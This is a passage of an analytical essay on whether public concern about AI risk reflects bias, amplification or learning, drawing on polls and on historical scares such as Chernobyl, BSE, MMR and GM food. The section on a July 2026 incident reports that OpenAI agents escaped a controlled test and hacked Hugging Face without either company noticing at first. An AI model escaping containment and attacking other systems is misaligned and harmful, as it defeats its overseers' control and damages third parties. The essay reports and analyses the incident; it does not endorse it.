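The framework's other weakness is that it can describe almost any result after the fact. If concern rises, one can say that media and institutions amplified the signal, and if it doesn't, that they dampened it. Kasperson and colleagues say that even direct experience can raise or lower concern, since experience of driving reassures people and experience of tornadoes alarms them. They called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict reactions to new risks.

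The social amplification framework makes some claims that could be proven false. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, found that amplification across 128 hazard events was systematically related to the features of the hazards. There would be no reason to expect this if the framework were only a label for whatever happened. Kasperson and colleagues also expect heavier coverage to increase concern even when it is accurate and balanced, and public disputes between experts to make people more worried about a danger they already fear. Pachur's results cast doubt on the prediction about coverage for ordinary causes of death, but AI catastrophe may be different because nobody knows a victim.

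The 1988 paper also lists events that could send a strong signal, and several have close parallels in AI.

| Event in the 1988 paper | What people may conclude | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists report damage to the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk exists | The extinction statement of May 2023 |
| Waste spreads beyond its dump | The managers are not in control | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
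| Officials resign over a matter of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks | An Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 |
| Regulators say that a contaminant poses very little risk | The managers don't care who gets hurt | Reassurance from companies or government |

If public concern didn't change after events like these, that would count against the framework.

### The 2023 extinction statement

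The Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't say how likely extinction is or when it might happen. Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that the media filled this gap. Some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that experts thought extinction might be near. That would be amplification even if the experts were right to be worried. But Morris cites only one article as an example and doesn't measure how common such headlines were.

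Internet searches suggest that the statement made people briefly curious. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out, though from a very low base. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches about suicides linked to chatbots rose much more. According to the paper, search data are volatile and don't predict lasting political action. People also search for things that don't worry them.

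Polls provide little evidence about whether the statement changed minds. YouGov asked American voters about it in July 2023, but a single poll taken afterwards can't show a change. Pew's surveys show that concern rose between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT also launched in that period.

### The Hugging Face attack and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew about the breach at first. OpenAI paused some training in August and September, and major AI companies called for slower development in September. The framework predicts a strong public reaction because an unfamiliar technology had escaped its managers' control.

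Two pollsters each repeated a question before and after the attack, and neither found an increase in concern about AI. The share of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September, although it had risen by 11 points in the year before March without such an attack. Almost no one named AI in answer to Gallup's monthly question about the country's biggest problem, either before or after the attack. Neither question is an ideal test, since an attack on another company may not change what people expect in their daily lives or displace the economy as their main concern.

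A third series did rise slightly. The Straits Times reports that 39% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Each poll of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about 4.2 points (3 × √2), and the rise could be chance. Both polls came after the attack, so comparing them can at most test the effect of September's news. People did notice that news, since 69% said they had followed coverage of the companies' calls to slow down.

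Comparing different pollsters is not a reliable way to fill the gaps, because the results depend on which ones we choose. Concern appears to have fallen after the attack if we compare two polls on the pace of AI development. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% thought AI was developing too fast, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the figure at 64% in late September. Polls on extinction suggest a rise instead. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters in early June thought AI was likely to cause extinction, while an October poll of adults described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that 33% saw a high risk of it. The questions and samples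 were different, so neither pair is good evidence of a change.

Dates can also mislead readers. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* appeared on 19 August, soon after the attack, but Pew had done the interviews in June. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but the attack was only one of many things that happened in between. None of these polls isolates the effect of OpenAI's pauses in training.

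On this evidence, the attack did not cause a large, general rise in concern. A supporter of the framework could say that reassuring signals offset the alarming ones, but this would count in the framework's favour only if the supporter had identified those signals beforehand.

### Warnings, reassurance and trust

AI companies both amplify and dampen concern. Kasperson and colleagues expected people to discount a press release from the nuclear industry because the industry has an interest in seeming safe. It is unusual for a company to say that its own product could kill everyone. People may find the warning more believable because it seems to go against the company's interests, or they may agree with Weiss-Blatt and colleagues that it is a form of advertising.

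Low public trust makes it harder for companies to reassure people about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The 1988 list suggests that people who think a company is careless may take its assurances as a sign that it isn't paying attention.

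The American government has also sent mixed signals. ABC News reports that President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", but also met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In ABC's October poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would cause extinction. The gap is consistent with Republicans following Trump, but it may be older than his remark.

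Some campaigners plan to use the availability heuristic deliberately. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that the story of a teenager's suicide can make people think such cases are more common than they are, and recommends vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". This is close to what Kuran and Sunstein mean by an availability campaign. Such a campaign could lead to useful safety rules but also mislead people about how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

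### Amplification or learning?

Even if concern had risen sharply after the attack, that wouldn't prove that anyone had amplified it, because people should change their minds when they get new evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that AI companies can't reliably contain their systems. If they can't, she expects a serious escape in any given year with a probability of 50%, and if they can, 5%. After an escape, she should put the chance that they can't at

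(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 81%.

Her concern has nearly tripled without any bias or sensational headlines. By the same reasoning, a year without an escape should lower her estimate from 30% to about 18%. People who grow more worried after every incident but never less worried in quiet periods are not learning in this way. Neither are people who grow more worried with each report they read of the same attack, unless the report contains something new.

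Learning can also explain why poll results barely change. Someone who was already 95% sure that companies couldn't contain their systems would become more than 99% sure after the attack, but would give a pollster the same answer. This can't fully explain Quinnipiac's results, though, because a third of respondents still expected AI to do more good than harm.

The attack was evidence that AI agents can hack into other companies' systems, but much weaker evidence that they will kill everyone. In ABC's October poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. We would expect this order if people had learned from the attack, but they might have given the same answers in June.

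People can learn only from incidents that somebody detects and reports. Since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face noticed the attack at first, smaller attacks could go undetected, and a company that discovered one might prefer not to report it. The public would then hear about fewer incidents than happen and worry too little, even if everyone reasoned correctly about the news.

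## Were earlier charges of irrational public fear correct?

People who think the public is irrationally afraid of AI can point to nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines, all of which frightened many people more than they frightened experts. Judging each case requires asking whether the danger was as small as the critics of public fear said, and whether they were right about why people were afraid. They could be right about the danger but wrong about the reasons, because opponents of even a safe technology may have good reasons to distrust the people in charge of it.

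In these disputes, experts often relied on the *knowledge-deficit account*, the idea that people oppose a technology because they don't understand the science and will accept it once someone explains it. In 1969 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was planning a campaign of "sober rebuttal" against opposition to nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International. "They always go back to Windscale," he complained, referring to the British nuclear site where a fire in 1957 had led the authorities to ban milk from 17 farms.

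### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has killed few people for the amount of electricity it produces, although its opponents have had several disasters to cite. Hannah Ritchie of the research website Our World in Data estimates that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with 24.6 for coal, which kills mainly through air pollution. Her nuclear figure includes about 430 deaths from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and about 2,300 from the Fukushima accident of 2011. The evacuation, rather than radiation, caused nearly all of the Fukushima deaths.

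Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Replacing 430 deaths with 4,000 raises the nuclear figure to about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour, but coal is still about 350 times as deadly. On the record so far, critics of public fear were right about the danger of nuclear power.

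The psychological explanation behind these charges is more doubtful. Soviet officials attributed many of the illnesses people reported after Chernobyl to *radiophobia*, an irrational fear of radiation. Fear did do harm, and the Chernobyl Forum considered damage to mental health the accident's largest public health problem. But the authorities had waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the burning reactor, so its residents had good reason to doubt what officials told them afterwards.

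The psychologists who studied dread had found that people feared a rare nuclear disaster, not the usual death toll. Official estimates of that danger gave the public little to rely on. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a 1975 American study that put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. If a country's reactors have run for a combined 500 years, the chance that at least one such accident has happened is about 2% by the lower estimate and about 87% by the higher one. Both the industry and its opponents could find support in that range. Hansen and Tickner conclude that stopping construction because of possible accidents and leaks "might not have been irrational".

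Public fear was also not the main reason American companies stopped ordering reactors. High interest rates had made plants expensive to build, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. By September 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident, companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by at least a year. Fourteen months later, they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine.

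Hansen and Tickner cite these costs and the problem of radioactive waste to argue that opposition to nuclear power was not a false alarm. The argument about waste is relevant, but high costs, though a reason not to buy a reactor, don't show that it is dangerous.

### What the sheep farmers knew

Chernobyl also led to a famous study of why people distrust experts. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the accident onto British hills 4,000 kilometres away. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) describes what followed. The government first assured people there was no risk to health. Officials then found lamb in Cumbria, in north-west England, with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the limit. On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. With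 similar restrictions elsewhere, the controls covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national total.

Three weeks seemed long enough because a lamb gets rid of half its caesium every 12 days. After 21 days, a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram should be down to

1,500 × 0.5^(21/12) ≈ 446,

less than half the limit. But this works only if the lamb stops eating contaminated grass. Government scientists expected the soil to trap the caesium, as the clay of lowland fields does. The acidic, peaty soil of the hills doesn't, so new grass kept absorbing it.

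On 10 July 1986, a minister still spoke in Parliament of the housewife's "confidence in the prudent safety levels" that the government had adopted (Hansard, 1986). Two weeks later, the government made the ban indefinite. It lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed the Cumbrian farmers in the late 1980s. Wynne argues in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that whether people accept scientific advice depends mainly on how far they trust the institutions that give it. The farmers had watched official scientists make confident predictions, get them wrong and fail to admit it. The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew. They told farmers to keep lambs back from sale, although a hill farm has too little good pasture to feed them for long. They kept sheep on a small plot for a field experiment, against the advice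 of farmers, who knew that sheep behave differently on the open hill.

Some farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next to Windscale on the coast below them. Officials assured them that it didn't, but neither the farmers nor the officials could check, because nobody had measured radioactivity in the hills before Chernobyl. These farmers trusted scientists from a local research institute more than the officials, partly because those scientists were open about what they didn't know.

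The knowledge-deficit account fails here because the scientists' ignorance of hill soils did more damage than the farmers' ignorance of physics. Even Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book that took Wynne's study as its model, accepts that the official advice was based on false assumptions about how caesium behaves in upland soil. The reviewer thought it "hardly surprising" that local people in such studies found science difficult and distrusted experts.

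But the farmers' good reasons for distrust don't show that the lamb was dangerous. Monitors tested more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas in 1989 and found none above the limit. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 estimated that people who ate a lot of this lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year if the controls ended, about a fifth of the usual limit for the public. The Food Standards Agency concluded that the controls were no longer proportionate to such a low risk. Unlike most of the public, the farmers worked with the sheep every day and lost income when the officials were wrong, so their reasons for distrust may not explain why someone in London feared nuclear power.

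### British beef

Officials who worry about public overreaction can make a danger worse. In 1986 British scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that spread through cattle feed made from other animals. The government banned some practices in case people could catch it, but repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably infected humans.

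The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote, and were therefore "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. Some statements failed to mention that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses and others followed the precautions, which made it sound as though people couldn't catch BSE. The people who had to carry out the precautions weren't told about the possible risk to humans, and the inquiry found that disbelief in this risk made enforcement less rigorous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry described the policy as one of "sedation", and the policy's aims included protecting beef exports.

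Nisbet counts 178 deaths from the human form of the disease, or roughly 1 in 330,000 in a population of about 58 million, so the risk to any one person was small. But officials couldn't have known this in 1990, and the slaughter of more than 4 million cattle may have helped keep the number low. Officials were wrong to suggest that the disease couldn't spread to people, and they had little evidence that the public would panic if told the truth. When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and had less trust in later official statements about risk.

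### The MMR vaccine

Less than two years later, British parents had to decide whether to trust another official reassurance, and this time it was correct. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* of 12 children with bowel problems and, in most cases, autism. It suggested that these conditions were linked to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Parents or doctors recalled the first signs appearing within about two weeks of vaccination. Vaccination rates in Britain then fell.

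The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the timing was more than coincidence. Suppose that 600,000 children have the vaccine each year, and that 1 in 500 of them first show signs of autism in the following 12 months. If the vaccine has no effect, those signs will still appear within two weeks of vaccination in about 46 children a year (1,200 ÷ 26). Large studies that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children found no link, as Hansen and Tickner report. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the suggested link in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

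The critics of public fear were therefore right about the danger. Availability plausibly explains some of the fear, because a parent who saw a child change shortly after an injection would remember it vividly and might tell others. But many parents had heard that a doctor had reported a possible danger in a leading medical journal, so they were following an expert, though a bad one. The BSE affair may have made them more willing to do so, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The government's mistake about beef didn't mean it was also wrong about the vaccine.

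### Genetically modified food

Safety reviews of genetically modified (GM) food also support the critics. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2016) examined about 900 publications and found no good evidence that foods from the GM crops then on sale were less safe to eat than other foods. This finding doesn't guarantee that every future crop will be safe, and it doesn't settle disputes about farming practices and corporate power.

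Psychologists have given several explanations for why people oppose GM food anyway. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, surveyed Americans and found that 64% were opposed. Of these, 71% agreed that GM food should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. People in this group also tended to feel more disgust than other respondents at the idea of eating it. If they meant what they said, their opposition isn't a miscalculation of risk, and no safety review could change their minds. But people often agree with sweeping statements in surveys, and someone convinced that GM food is dangerous may have trouble setting the danger aside when they answer.

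The finding that best supports the knowledge-deficit account comes from *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019). More extreme opponents scored lower on a test of science and genetics but rated their own understanding of GM food higher. The researchers found a similar pattern in France and Germany, but not for attitudes to climate change. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people genetics would reduce their opposition, and giving people information about nanotechnology didn't increase their support for it.

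*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), by Marris, Wynne and colleagues, found a different pattern in its 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants often knew little about genetics, but many of their questions were about institutions. They asked who had decided to introduce GM food, who would benefit and who would take responsibility if something went wrong. They saw BSE as a typical example of how officials and companies behave.

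The survey and focus group findings are compatible, since someone can misunderstand genes and also have good reasons to distrust a regulator. Test scores don't measure distrust of institutions, and people explaining themselves to each other in a discussion will probably give their more respectable reasons. The evidence doesn't support the idea that everyone who opposed GM food did so because of the same mistake.

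### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A handful of famous cases can't show how often alarm is mistaken. The largest attempt to find out is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). The chapter by Hansen and Tickner, written later for the European Environment Agency (EEA), describes the same work. The researchers searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

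They then checked each case, mainly against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They classed a case as a *regulatory false positive* if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the danger didn't exist. Only four cases qualified. The table counts the verdicts in the researchers' list.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
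|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion, Love Canal |
| The jury is still out | 32 | GM organisms, mobile phones, BSE |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine, fluoridated water |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, Three Mile Island |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

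Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". But the number of false alarms depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all of them turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to 41% (36 of the 88 cases).

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objects that the researchers accepted dangers as real on weak evidence. He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause. He says they also counted a danger as real because nobody had found a safe level of exposure. Such criteria would hide false alarms, even if there were many. Love Canal may be one of these false alarms. Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk, while Kuran and Sunstein use it to illustrate how a society can become alarmed without good evidence.

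Some verdicts are wrong in the other direction. The chapter, published in 2013, still lists BSE as undecided, although the BSE Inquiry had called the link between BSE and the human disease "clearly established" 13 years earlier. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they publish the full list so that anyone can reclassify them.

A larger problem is that most of the cases came from a few works by critics of regulation. The list therefore shows how reliable those critics were when they alleged a false alarm, but not how often precautions are unnecessary. Measuring that would require a sample of all precautions, including those nobody complained about. If regulators took 1,000 precautions and 100 were pointless, critics might write about only 20 of those 100.

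All 14 cases in the European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, were dangers that governments had ignored. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), says that its editors and advisers selected the topics, and names Hansen as one of the editors. The agency's claim that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers therefore rests on two lists compiled in different ways, neither of them a random sample.

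### Who raised the false alarms?

The 88 cases are about regulation, so they provide little evidence of whether the public was too frightened. The MMR scare, an obvious example of unfounded public fear, doesn't count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

In three of the four cases that do count, the alarm came from experts or officials. The US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, received a warning label in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism is irrelevant to humans. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one. Government advisers feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

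Only a fifth of Americans received the swine flu vaccine before the government stopped the programme, and the pandemic never came. The vaccine seemed to increase the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, from less than one case per million people to between five and ten. By mid-December, the government knew of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

Even so, the decision may have been reasonable at the time, although no pandemic followed. The government expected to spend $135 million, and the last two flu pandemics had cost the country $3.9 billion and $7 billion. If vaccination halved the cost of a $3.9 billion pandemic, the programme would break even at a 7% chance of a pandemic (0.135 ÷ 1.95). The lawsuits and side effects raised the real cost.

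Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs, is the only one of the four in which public fear clearly played a large part. American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 after finding problems in animals that had eaten irradiated food. Later reviews found such food safe to eat, and regulators began approving it again in the 1980s, but many shoppers still avoided it. Some may have worried about workers' safety, or suspected that companies would use irradiation to cover up dirty factories. Hansen and Tickner think the second worry is reasonable.

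### Averted disasters and forgotten warnings

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor uses past alarms to cast doubt on warnings about AI. He lists predictions that war, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming would destroy civilisation, and notes that civilisation has survived. He thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, even if no one has refuted the argument for it.

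Landau-Taylor includes pollution among the failed predictions, but he also says that wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If warnings helped bring about those changes, the lack of a disaster is partly evidence that the warnings worked. A defender of Landau-Taylor could answer that pollution would never have ended civilisation, even without the clean-up. That may be true, but civilisation's survival after a clean-up doesn't prove it.

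A list of failed extinction predictions also has a selection effect, because nobody would have survived to list a correct one. The record is more useful for judging predictions of disasters that people could survive, such as the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected in the 1970s. The failure of those predictions is a good reason to trust similar forecasts less. It is weaker evidence about AI, where different people are making a different argument. Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction should be evaluated on its technical merits.

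The choice of cases can produce almost any verdict. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), which defends a forecast of no change in global temperature, found 26 environmental alarms that its authors considered similar to alarm about warming. Hansen and Tickner, however, classify warming as a real risk. Readers would expect the next environmental warning to be false if they trusted the list of 26 alarms, but true if they knew only the EEA's first volume.

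A fairer method is to collect the warnings from some period before asking which were correct. The sociologist Allan Mazur did something similar with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including those about fluoridation, the insecticide DDT and birth control pills. He judged them with 30 to 50 years of hindsight and looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones, such as who first raised the alarm and how the media covered it. A grant summary on Grantome describes a similar plan to reassess more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973. This method prevents researchers from choosing only the warnings that suit their argument, but it misses warnings too obscure for anyone to have recorded.

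Researchers can sometimes tell an averted disaster from a false alarm by comparing people who took a precaution with people who didn't, as they did when they cleared the MMR vaccine. When everyone takes the precaution, researchers can still check whether the supposed cause of harm exists, as they did when they found that saccharin affects rats and humans differently. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, only the second method will be available, because nobody can compare a world that restricted AI with one that didn't.

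The historical cases give some support to the view that the public can greatly overestimate a danger, since MMR and irradiated food were safer than many people believed. They give much less support to any general explanation of why this happens. Farmers, parents and shoppers had different reasons for doubting experts, and critics who blamed ignorance or panic rarely tested those explanations. We therefore can't conclude from an earlier mistake about vaccines that someone who fears AI today is mistaken, or from BSE that they are right.

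## Are bias diagnoses applied only to conclusions already rejected?

The British officials who insisted that beef was safe tried to prevent public overreaction but overlooked the faults in their own reassurances. The *bias blind spot* is psychologists' term for the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. If writers on AI share it, they may look for biases only behind opinions they already reject.

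### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students may be right to think they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students also rated themselves as less biased, though the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). Travellers at San Francisco's airport also thought they were less biased than other travellers there that day.

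The students rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, though the difference could be due to chance. A missed deadline or a shaking voice makes these failings obvious, but people get no such signal when they judge a piece of evidence too favorably.

Pronin and colleagues think the blind spot comes partly from *naive realism*, the assumption that one sees the world as it is. People who assume this need to explain why others disagree, and bias is an easy explanation. Pronin (2007) adds in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people look for their own biases by examining their thoughts, although biases mostly operate without awareness. This would explain why both sides of an argument accuse each other of bias. But the surveys asked about bias in general, so they don't show that people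 accuse only their opponents.

The effect has replicated. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated themselves as less biased than other people, and the difference was large (d = 1.00). Unlike the Stanford students, they also rated themselves as having fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, but the gap was larger for biases.

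Part of the blind spot may come from the questionnaire. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) found it for all 18 biases they tested, but they point out that the questions begin by telling participants that people show these biases. Participants who believe this should rate the average person as biased, but they still have to judge whether they are biased themselves. In the first of two experiments, 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, and 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, as this explanation predicts.

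Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that the blind spot was slightly larger in people who did better on measures of thinking ability. Mandel and colleagues found the same in both of their experiments, with a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Another team they cite did not find this. In the 2012 study, people with larger blind spots generally did no better on tests of actual bias, which suggests that greater ability didn't justify their belief that they were less biased.

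This finding is narrower than the claim in the title of a *New Yorker* article about the research, "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong forum post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* corrects the article by quoting West and his colleagues, who say that most biases are weaker in people with greater cognitive ability. A clever commentator may therefore make fewer mistakes than other people and still fail to notice their own.

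### Harder questions for unwelcome evidence

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed a change meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed. People waited longer before accepting this result when it meant they had the deficiency.

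People similarly accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value but scrutinise those that don't, a pattern Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to explain. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) describes two experiments on affirmative action and gun control in which participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and tried to rebut the others. Yudkowsky, describing an earlier version of this work, reports that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to such errors because they knew more that they could use to rebut opposing arguments. That last finding deserves caution, since most attempts to replicate a similar finding about numeracy have failed.

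Closer scrutiny can also be reasonable, because people with different starting beliefs, like Ann and Bob, should judge the same study differently. Even the saliva test can be read this way, because most people expect to be healthy.

Lists of biases make this uneven scrutiny easier. A reader who thinks AI extinction is absurd can attribute a warning to availability bias, yet accept an equally speculative reassurance without asking what might have biased its author. Yudkowsky worries that teaching people about biases can harm them by giving them another reason to dismiss evidence they dislike.

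### Seven texts about AI

The table compares seven chosen texts that explain attitudes to AI through psychology. The comparison is interpretive and does not measure the debate. Measuring the debate would require a random sample of articles and fixed rules for classifying them.

| Text | What it mainly explains, and how | What it concedes | Evidence about judgments of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Calm, through availability, scope insensitivity and other biases | Vivid detail can make a frightening scenario seem too likely | None |
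| Critch | Calm among developers, through optimism bias, illusion of control and others | Scope insensitivity can also lead people to overestimate a risk | None |
| PauseAI | Calm, through normalcy bias, denial and others | Every past prediction of the end of the world has failed | None |
| Weiss-Blatt and colleagues | Alarm, through incentives and film imagery | AI can pose real threats | Public statements and one editor's readership figures |
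| James A. Lewis | Alarm, through the appeal of scary stories | Nuclear war was a real existential threat | No experiments |
| Ng, in The Batch | Alarm among experts, through incentives and commitment and consistency bias | AI has harmful applications that need attention | None |
| Roy-Stang and Davies | Both, through twenty headings | The same bias can push people in opposite directions | None, but proposals for studies |

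None of the seven sources measures how much a bias affects anyone's view of AI. Yudkowsky, Critch, and Roy-Stang and Davies concede that biases can produce the opposite error. The other four concessions are about facts, such as the failure of past prophecies. These are easier to make because they don't suggest that the writer's own side might be biased.

Critics of alarm about AI think films about murderous machines frighten audiences into overestimating the risk, while PauseAI thinks the same films lead audiences to underestimate it because the hero wins. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner applies the availability heuristic more even-handedly. He thinks both experts and ordinary citizens turn to fiction because there are few historical examples of a technology that might end the world.

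Choosing biases to fit one side can be innocent. A writer who has good evidence that people are too calm about AI risk will naturally look for biases that explain why. But it is a mistake to then treat that explanation as further evidence that they are too calm.

Even people who look for bias in their own thinking tend to choose opinions they have already given up rather than examine ones they still hold. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on why he hadn't worried about it earlier: "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". Yudkowsky illustrates his own overconfidence with his old claim, which he now calls gibberish, that there was a 90% chance AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025.

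### How the same research fits either attitude

In *prospect theory* (1979), their account of how people choose between gambles, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people overweight small probabilities, meaning they act as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than they are. Their evidence came from gambles with stated odds.

In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared such gambles with ones that people had to learn about by trying them. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 units and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the people who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Of those who had to learn the odds by sampling the outcomes, only 28% did, apparently because they gave the rare large loss too little weight. Many had sampled so few times that they had seldom or never seen it.

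Yudkowsky describes an investment that shows how experience can mislead people. It has a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000, so on average it loses $10.20. But someone who makes the investment 30 times has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing only gains.

People who think the public is too worried about AI can cite the first finding to argue that readers overweight a 5% chance of extinction, while those who think it is too calm can cite the second to argue that people who have used chatbots for three years without a disaster underweight that chance. Both arguments would rest on real research, and both could apply to the same person.

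To choose between a diagnosis of overreaction and one of underreaction, researchers would have to find out whether description or experience influences people's views of AI more. Nobody has experienced human extinction, which may make description more influential. However, the experiments on described gambles gave people exact odds that they had no reason to doubt, whereas readers of an AI forecast may not believe the number. The experiments also inferred the overweighting of rare events from people's choices, so they don't show that people overestimate the probability of extinction.

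### Do psychologists see too many biases?

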